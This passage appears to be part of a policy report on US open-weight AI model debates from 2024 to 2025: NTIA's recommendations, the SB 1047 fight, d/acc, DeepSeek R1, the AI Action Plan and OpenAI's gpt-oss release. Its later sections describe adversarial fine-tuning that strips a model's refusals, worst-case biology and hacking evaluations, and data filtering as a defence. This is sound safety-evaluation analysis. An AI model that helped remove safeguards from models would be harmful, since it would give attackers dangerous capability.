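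None of these organisations asked the government to restrict the models available at the time. They disagreed mainly about who has to prove what, so they could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. If tests of a powerful new model were inconclusive, the developer would have to withhold the weights under MIRI's standard, because nobody had shown that releasing them was safe. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted solid evidence before any government intervention, so under its standard the developer could publish them.

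Some commenters who disagreed about openness agreed that AI needed better tests. The free-market Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) opposed government decisions about openness but called on policymakers to help industry standardise and deploy ways of evaluating AI. MIRI, OpenAI and Meta also wanted better tests, but MIRI wanted a regulator to act on the results, while Meta wanted to decide for itself how to act on them.

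### Three options

NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness.

Restricting open weights could keep models with special biological training away from amateurs and slow rival countries that build on American work. But NTIA thought it would also hinder research on safety and bias, reduce transparency, and push talent and investment towards more permissive countries. If foreign developers kept publishing weights, the danger would remain despite the restriction. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, likewise told NTIA that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for software.

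NTIA's most direct reason was the lack of evidence. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It cited RAND's biological study, which had found no significant difference. The evidence on cyberattacks was less reassuring, because criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. But hackers already had many free tools, and NTIA could not tell how much open models added.

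NTIA also argued that banning open models would prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to decide whether to ban them. This argument is good when the likely harms are small or reversible, but much weaker for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the evidence could be the pandemic itself. NTIA recognised that proof of danger might appear only after a release, and its main answer was to study closed models first, since open models usually match them later.

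NTIA rejected a purely hands-off policy because it would leave the government unable to understand new risks or prepare for them. Actively promoting openness could make some of the risks worse. Monitoring has drawbacks too. The government would need to hire many specialists, and small companies might struggle with reporting duties. Companies might also have to disclose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that a badly run programme could waste money without making anyone much safer.

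### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA chose a policy with three repeating stages. In the first, the government would collect evidence by funding research, encouraging audits and requiring them where appropriate. It would decide which models needed testing before developers published their weights, and make the results public where possible. Officials would keep a list of specific dangers, including unlikely ones, and choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses for each in advance.

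The second stage was to compare the evidence with those thresholds. NTIA's *Recommendations* gave special attention to the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. During this period the government can see a danger coming and still prevent its spread. The commenters disagreed about how long it lasted:

| Commenter | Estimated lag of open models |
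|---|---|
| MIRI | About two years |
| Center for AI Policy | About 18 months |
| Stability AI | Eight to ten months, down from about 28 |
| Unlearn.AI | Six months to a year |
| Meta and EleutherAI | Too variable to estimate reliably |

The estimates come from different models and tests, so they are not strictly comparable, but the length of the lag affects whether governments can respond in time. NTIA took nine months after Biden's order to publish a report that recommended no restrictions. By July 2026 the British estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities was shorter than that, so a government that started work only when a closed model became dangerous would probably not finish before open models caught up. A shorter lag strengthens the case for NTIA's plan to prepare responses in advance.

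Thresholds also go out of date. Biden's order used 10<sup>26</sup> calculations during training as a cutoff for some duties. MIRI accepted this as adequate for the time being, but estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. On that estimate, after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power, well under the cutoff. MIRI wanted a regulator that could lower thresholds quickly. NTIA agreed that simple numerical thresholds would become obsolete and proposed also considering a model's training data, its test results and the number of people using it.

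In the third stage, the government would act if the marginal risks of a class of models substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA's options included requiring a licence before release, allowing public use only through a hosted service, prohibiting distribution entirely, and ordering hosting sites to remove restricted weights. NTIA thought such measures would burden developers heavily and should require significant evidence. It suggested that existing export law might authorise some of them, but left the legal questions to others.

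Often a different measure would work better. The government could control dangerous materials, improve email filters or help victims of abusive images. NTIA illustrated the choice with a template for weapons, which depended on who could build one with a model's help and how easily they could buy the materials:

| Who could make a weapon with the model's help | Where they could get the materials | What the government would consider |
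|---|---|---|
| Someone with a specialised doctorate | Lightly regulated specialist supplier | Nothing |
| Someone with a specialised master's degree | Specialist supplier with no legal restrictions | Restricting the models or the materials |
| An average person | Heavily regulated supplier | Restricting the models |

NTIA stressed that these were illustrations and that subject experts would have to set the real thresholds. Still, the template handles gradual increases in risk better than NTIA's definition of marginal risk, because it is based on what people can do with a model, regardless of how much the previous release already allowed. In the invented example of ten releases, one model would eventually bring weapons within reach of someone with less training and trigger a review, even though it added no more than the others. By then similar models would already be public, so the government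 might have to control materials instead.

### The outcome for each camp and the loss of the executive order

NTIA gave companies and free-market groups that opposed restrictions the advice they most wanted. It also adopted marginal risk as its standard, as many of them had asked. But it did not rule out mandatory audits, pre-release testing or licensing, which fits poorly with leaving openness to the market.

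Safety advocates got a commitment to monitoring and an acknowledgement that restrictions might become necessary. However, NTIA required significant evidence of danger before a restriction, while MIRI wanted confidence in safety before a release. NTIA also said little about MIRI's main fear, that AI will escape human control. In an endnote, it called this risk "as-yet speculative" and said it was too early to discuss in depth, although Biden's order had listed it as one of three examples of serious danger.

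President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report. The revocation removed the requirement that developers of the largest models tell the government about their training and safety tests, which would have supplied some of the evidence NTIA wanted. It did not end any existing monitoring programme, because NTIA's recommendations had never been binding.

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That autumn the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's open models with leading American ones. This was close to the measurement of open and closed models that NTIA had recommended for the second stage of its cycle. But the comparison did not include a level of danger at which the government would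 restrict weights, or a prepared response in case a model reached that level.

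## Andreessen Horowitz and the fight over California's SB 1047

NTIA could only advise the president, but California's legislature could impose binding rules on the state's many AI companies. On 7 February 2024, two weeks before NTIA began taking comments, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, including some that other people might cause with altered copies of those models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm usually called a16z, was among the bill's loudest opponents. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had spent the previous year arguing that regulating AI was more dangerous than building it, and had made open models central to that argument.

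### Andreessen's essay and manifesto

Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone is "a profound category error". Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, he wrote, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This answers only one version of the fear, because many safety advocates worry about a system that does harm while pursuing a goal people gave it. Such a system needs no survival instinct, just as a chess program needs none to take its opponent's pieces.

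In the essay, which a16z published on its website in June 2023, Andreessen did accept one danger, that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thought existing laws already covered the bad uses, since hacking and making bioweapons are crimes, and he wanted defenders to use AI to prevent them. He dismissed a ban as futile because AI is only "math and code", so enforcing one would mean monitoring every computer. That argument applies much better to published weights than to the training that produces them, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and a government can regulate those companies without monitoring everyone's laptop. Andreessen wanted no such regulation. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he proposed that companies build AI as aggressively as they could and that open-source AI spread without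 barriers.

That October, Andreessen openly endorsed accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and called the deaths AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and included two e/acc accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, among his "patron saints". Because Andreessen considers the danger of an AI catastrophe imaginary, his accusation of murder counts only the deaths that delay would cause. If faster progress did make a catastrophe more likely, he would have to weigh the people it might kill against those AI would save.

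The manifesto does not discuss open weights, but leading e/acc figures supported them. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist Forbes identified in December 2023 as the person behind Beff Jezos, presented open-source AI as a way to stop a few companies and the government from controlling the technology.

### Competition, freedom, China and risk

Andreessen based his argument about competition on Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was harmful, and bootleggers got rich once it was illegal. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2010 financial reforms.

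The firm then applied this argument to particular policies. In an open letter to President Biden in November 2023, Andreessen, Horowitz, Yann LeCun and others objected to his executive order's broad definition of dual-use models, which they feared would burden small companies and open-source developers. Horowitz called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). In July 2024 he and Andreessen published an agenda for "Little Tech", their term for start-ups. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to these companies and promised to support politicians who helped them and oppose those who did not. The agenda is about start-ups in general, so it supports open weights mainly because start-ups can build on them cheaply.

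Andreessen's argument about freedom is a stronger justification for publishing weights. He compared attempts to control what AI models say with the policing of social media, where he thought narrow rules against terrible content had inevitably grown into broad censorship. He thought the stakes were higher for AI because it would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". Anyone with the weights can change what a model will say without permission. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, an a16z announcement, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) praised developers for "removing censorship from LLM outputs", among other work. Safety advocates would call some of the same work removing safeguards. The same technique can remove a model's refusals to discuss politics or its refusals to help make a pathogen, so a developer who publishes the weights allows both.

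The China argument supports open weights less clearly. Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and spread its system of authoritarian control, so America should build as fast as possible. This is a reason for speed, but Chinese companies can also download any weights that American companies release. Horowitz has since argued, in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), that American laboratories could never have kept their secrets from China, and that Chinese open models would spread Chinese values to devices around the world, for example in what they say about Tiananmen Square. He based the claim about secrets on how many Chinese nationals work at Google and OpenAI, which is not evidence that any of them stole anything. The argument about values is stronger, because people will use open models whether or not American companies release them. Casado, Midha and Torenberg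 credited China's rapid progress with helping to turn Washington towards open source in *The State of American AI Policy* (2025).

The firm was careless with the facts about risk. Critics call AI models black boxes because nobody can fully explain how they reach their outputs. The letter to Biden stated that recent advances had "resolved" this problem, and a16z made the same claim in evidence to the British Parliament. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, later admitted that the claim was false. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. The claim also weakened the firm's own case for open weights, because interpretability research is one of the best reasons to publish them.

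Andreessen argued that people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI have an interest in doing so. The same is true of investors who oppose regulation. a16z (2024) told Wiener that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. It had led a funding round for Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta. But a16z had also invested in OpenAI, which sold access to closed models. Its financial interest was therefore more in light regulation generally than in open weights.

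### What SB 1047 required

The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its requirements changed considerably over the year, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August.

| Provision | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
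|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or likely to perform about as well; no minimum cost | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations costing more than $100 million |
| Fine-tuned copies | Original developer responsible, however much others change the model | Responsibility passes to anyone who fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations costing more than $10 million |
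| Standard for developers | Reasonably exclude dangerous abilities, or add safeguards and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains | Take reasonable care, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains |
| Shutdown | All copies on machines in a person's "custody, control, or possession" | Only training and copies that the developer controls |
| False safety statements | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal penalty |

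The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 2024. As training methods improved, this performance test would have covered ever smaller and cheaper models, including ones built by academics. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), removed the test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

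In August, a16z argued that the bill would still burden start-ups, because many raise more than $100 million to train models. But the $100 million threshold applied to each model, so the bill would not cover a company that spent that much in total on several smaller ones. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, including the largest Llama 3.1, exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the developers had trained these models from scratch.

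Safety advocates had more reason to dislike the bill's minimum training cost. State officials could change the minimum number of calculations from 2027, but the dollar amount would rise only with inflation. If the price of computing power halved, a developer could train an equally dangerous model for $75 million instead of $150 million, and the bill would not cover it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), generally defended the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that other people were free to fine-tune. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI had also said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that total.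 Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computing power at which the bill would make them legally responsible for it.

Wiener's August amendments dealt with part of this. As Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, which protected hobbyists and most start-ups. The original developer would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. It would be liable for a criminal's use of an altered copy only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. The drafters also seem to have made a mistake, because the final definition of a derivative model, read literally, leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are the ones people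 were worried about.

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm among open-source developers, because they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The committee told them in June that they could "rest easy", since the duty covered only models they controlled. But as a16z pointed out on 2 August, the text applied that limit to derivatives and not to the covered model. The bill's supporters could answer that a downloaded copy counted as a derivative even if nobody had changed it, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied on this reading. The final text removed the ambiguity by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

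### What remained of the objection to ending open release

After the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) still told legislators that the bill would rule out open-sourcing large models. It compared developers to engine makers required to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around their engine. The comparison exaggerates, because the bill required reasonable care and prohibited only unreasonable risks.

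The developer of a large model with no dangerous abilities would have had to write and publish a safety plan, test the model, hire an auditor each year and report to the attorney general. It could then have published the weights. These duties would have cost little compared with the $100 million the company had just spent on computing power.

SB 1047 would have made it very difficult to release the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen and was safe only because it refused to. The bill required developers to assess what people could do by modifying a model, and specifically mentioned removing its safeguards. Since users can cheaply remove an open model's refusals, a developer could hardly have argued that those refusals made the release reasonable. A company offering the same model as a closed service could have met the bill's requirements by monitoring its customers.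 The bill was therefore stricter on open models in practice, though its wording was the same for both.

The Chamber's best example fell between these extremes. In it, a developer leaves dangerous biological material out of the training data, and a criminal later adds it through fine-tuning. Calvin wrote that the developer would not be liable if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. But almost nobody can build a $100 million model from scratch, so a court might well decide that the original model's general abilities had materially helped. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the training cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model, plus damages. A developer that gave its model away would have no customers from whom to recover that money.

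SB 1047 excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could find from sources other than covered models, so developers could not escape responsibility by pointing out that a rival's covered model provided the same information. This rule resembles the fixed comparison that Meta adopted in 2026, and it has the same drawback when an equally dangerous foreign model is already public.

The objection was therefore correct only in a narrow sense. SB 1047 would probably have stopped companies from publishing models above a certain level of danger and made them nervous about publishing models near that level. Safety advocates wanted the first effect, but neither Wiener nor the sponsors found a way to avoid the second. The bill would not have ended open release in general, and no open model available in August 2024 was large enough for it to cover.

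### Supporters and opponents

The fight over the bill is some of the best evidence for a sharp divide between AI safety advocates and accelerationists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, sponsored the bill together with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported it. a16z, Meta, LeCun and prominent e/acc accounts opposed it. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* also named Clement Delangue of Hugging Face as a critic. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, opposed the bill too, though it admitted in a statement quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) that the bill was not aimed at open source.

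In their comments to NTIA, these people had answered a hypothetical question about some future model. Now they had to support or oppose a particular law, and most of them took the side one would expect from the usual picture of the debate. Wiener amended the shutdown duty, the fine-tuning rules and the standard of care in response to critics, but this did little to change where people stood. The Chamber said that no clarification could fix what was "broken at its core".

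Many others did not fit the divide between safety advocates and accelerationists. Elon Musk had founded xAI to compete at the frontier and had published the weights of its first Grok model that March, yet he supported the bill, though he said it was "a tough call". He had warned about AI for years. The bill would have covered xAI's largest models, so supporting it went against his company's apparent interest, although the bill would have burdened his competitors as well.

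OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which fits poorly with Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers. If closed developers wanted regulation to protect them from open rivals, they should have welcomed a law that was harder on open models. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Two of its former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, criticised the company for opposing the bill. Anthropic withheld its support until the August amendments and then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. The theory could explain the opposition if closed companies hoped for weaker federal rules that they could influence more easily, but it would then be consistent with either support or opposition.

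More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, many of them against their employer's position. Some of the best-known opponents had little to do with accelerationism. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that it would harm academic research and open-source development. She was not a neutral critic, because a16z had invested in the start-up she was running.

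| Person or organisation | Position on the bill in August 2024 | Does it fit a sharp divide? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Yes |
| Hinton and Bengio | Support | Yes |
| a16z and Meta | Oppose | Yes |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after the amendments | Partly |
| Musk | Support | No, he was racing to build frontier models |
| OpenAI and Google | Oppose | No, they mainly sold closed models and accepted that AI could be catastrophic |
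| Pelosi and Li | Oppose | No, neither was an accelerationist |

The state Senate had first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a false sense of security when smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on open weights. His argument, if accepted, would support regulating more models, including the small open ones that the amendments had exempted.

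A month later, a16z's two founders, who had defended Little Tech, published *AI for Startups* with the two most senior executives of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). It called for collaboration between big and small companies.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin had already offered an alternative to both sides in "My techno-optimism", a November 2023 response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually costs lives, but thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could become more intelligent than people and displace them. He cited a survey in which machine learning researchers typically put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent.

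Buterin was equally worried about a single company or government controlling the technology. He therefore proposed "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised and democratic. He argued that society should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Better vaccines and air filters would make a pandemic less deadly, and more secure software would make hacking harder. If defence is easy enough, many people can have powerful tools without an authority deciding who deserves them. Buterin's first priority was to build these defences, whereas Sam Marks wanted developers to withhold dangerous weights until the defences existed.

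He doubted the e/acc view that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since one might pull far ahead of the rest. In May 2024, with SB 1047 before the legislature, he wrote that superintelligence was very risky and that people should resist those who rushed towards it. In the same post, he called open models that run on consumer hardware an important hedge against a future in which a few central servers mediate most human thought. He considered such models much less likely to cause a catastrophe than large companies or armies. A law that regulated large models and exempted small ones seemed acceptable to him in principle, but he feared that governments would gradually classify everything as large.

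Buterin's position is consistent as long as the models people can run at home are much weaker than the dangerous ones and defences arrive in time. Meta's Muse Spark Open is small enough to run on two Apple computers and far more capable than anything SB 1047's drafters had seen, so an exemption based on consumer hardware now covers more dangerous models than when he proposed it.

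## DeepSeek, US policy and OpenAI's open-weight release in 2025

On 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and it came close to the best closed models of the time. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) wrote that R1 shook the industry by offering this kind of reasoning at a much lower cost.

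### American restraint after R1

The debate over SB 1047 had mostly concerned American companies. Meta was then publishing some of the strongest open models, so a law that bound Meta could have kept models of that strength off the internet, at least for a while. NTIA had warned in 2024 that the danger would remain if foreign developers kept publishing. R1 made that objection practical rather than hypothetical, because anyone could now have avoided the effects of such a law by downloading a comparable Chinese model.

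The case for restraint weakened, but an American company that withheld a model more capable than any public one could still give defenders time to prepare. How much time would depend largely on how soon DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals released a comparable model. A safety advocate could reasonably conclude that the United States needed an agreement with China, while an accelerationist could reasonably conclude that it needed to build faster.

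Competition also gave people a new reason to want American open models. Nathan Lambert, who helped write Ai2's advice to the White House, wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that start-ups mostly built on Alibaba's Qwen models, while larger companies were more hesitant to use Chinese models. He gave himself about 18 months to finish what he called the American DeepSeek Project. He feared that academics would otherwise be left studying models that no longer resembled the frontier, a worry people can share whatever they believe about AI catastrophe.

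### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In the section on open models, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials first described the benefits to start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data, then turned to national competition. "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," they wrote. They thought such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

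The officials left the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer", but wanted the government to create a supportive environment. They proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent large amounts of computing power without long contracts. NTIA would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models, a year after advising the government to monitor such models for danger. Lambert welcomed the plan, but pointed out that giving many researchers a little computing power each would not produce a great open model.

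In the plan, officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. They reasoned that because America led in AI, dangers found in American models would probably show what its adversaries would soon have. NTIA had recommended studying closed models first for much the same reason. The centre would also check foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and study how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points. Lambert called the comparison of national values "a slippery slope in some ways".

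The plan did not set a level of danger at which a developer should withhold weights. Its firmest measure against biological risk would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. Screening works whichever model someone uses, Chinese or American, open or closed. Because it regulates DNA sales rather than AI, an administration hostile to regulating AI could adopt it, and it was one of the defences that Sam Marks had wanted in place before dangerous releases.

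The officials were willing to restrict some technology, and wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run models, but don't stop them from downloading American weights. The administration evidently judged that the influence gained from open models outweighed the benefit to China.

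### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

On 5 August, less than two weeks after the plan, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model nearly matched the company's closed o4-mini on core reasoning tests. OpenAI released both models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence without Meta's special rule for very large companies.

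OpenAI said the models would help organisations that could not afford closed services, support safety research and "expand democratic AI rails". But Sam Altman had admitted in January, after DeepSeek's success, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in March he announced that an open model was coming. Goldman saw the release as a response to competition and noted that OpenAI declined to compare the models' general performance with that of Chinese open models, some of which had recently beaten American rivals.

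OpenAI gave up little by releasing the models. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that it had built them from publicly known components, so rivals would not learn its secrets. OpenAI also had stronger closed models to sell and was about to launch GPT-5. Meta was moving in the opposite direction, which also made commercial sense. In the weeks before OpenAI's release, Zuckerberg had warned that Meta must be careful about what it open-sourced.

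In July, OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The company had told NTIA the year before that developers should test versions of open models retrained to cause harm, which it now had to do with its own model.

### Testing the worst case

Developers of open models had usually measured how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that refusal rates reveal little about a model whose refusals anyone can train away. The OpenAI team asked how capable gpt-oss-120b could become in biology and hacking if a skilled attacker retrained it, and whether it would then surpass existing models.

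They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This budget was generous given that the original training took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in each subject and kept the resulting versions private.

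They compared the retrained model with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had been treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High since July.

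| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | About level with the Chinese models, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 80% | Lower | About level with Kimi K2, one point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1, below o3 |
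| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above the Chinese models, below o3 |

SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already public but did not significantly advance the frontier. This fairly summarizes the average results, but the model's clearest lead over the Chinese models was on a test of unpublished procedures. That test measures hands-on knowledge that people cannot look up, which is one of the things novices lack most.

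The conclusion also depended on timing. When testing began, R1 was the main open model for comparison, and SecureBio generally found the retrained gpt-oss stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained model. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. This strengthens its claim about marginal risk, because the true gap was probably smaller than measured. It is less reassuring about absolute risk, because those three models were already public and the study did not establish how dangerous they could become.

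The hacking results were weaker. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them, which would probably attract attention on a live system. Extra training in hacking barely helped, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Developers were trying to fix those weaknesses in all their models, so the result offered little reassurance about later releases.

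Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker might do better with more varied training data or better tools. Most of their biology tests also used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous work. They warned that a series of open releases could reach the High level in small steps, a problem NTIA had only partly addressed. They said developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

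### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its methods. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. These changes included the test using unpublished laboratory procedures, which produced the finding least favourable to release. OpenAI rejected a recommendation to stop using the published procedures in its risk thresholds because it thought doing so would leave a major gap.

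METR (2025), which had made 17 of the recommendations, judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six most urgent ones. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would make a model High. OpenAI first described the decision as holistic and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them. The omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests while staying below High. If the fourth test was decisive, a small improvement on it might have changed the verdict on gpt-oss, but outsiders could not tell whether it was.

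The review was also narrow. The reviewers improved the tests but could not stop the release. They could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR said its conclusions did not change.

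### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. This seemed to achieve little, as Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction.

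The same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported much better results in *Deep Ignorance*, the study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of those in the main training stage. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

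The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than safeguards added after training did. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The likely explanation is that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to bring it back out, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues' models were far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that a search tool supplied, and none of the defences the team tried withstood an attacker who combined retraining with searching. This is a serious gap for a model like gpt-oss,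 which OpenAI had trained to browse the web. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology model's improvement to better browsing and the removal of refusals.

Casper and colleagues thought the conflicting results might come from differences in how the teams filtered their data. Removing half of a biology dataset, for example, still leaves a model plenty to learn from. But developers rarely publish enough detail to check this explanation. Casper and colleagues also considered it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The same problem applied when Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of a Kimi model in 2026.

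### Complaints from both sides

Özcan and colleagues, who want shared safety standards for open models, accepted that OpenAI's approach might seem sensible but objected that it relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. People also made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed. OpenAI had assumed that attackers would do this and had tested for it, so these versions don't show that it made a mistake. The objection about oversight is stronger, because OpenAI built the model, chose the tests, set the threshold and decided whether the model had passed.

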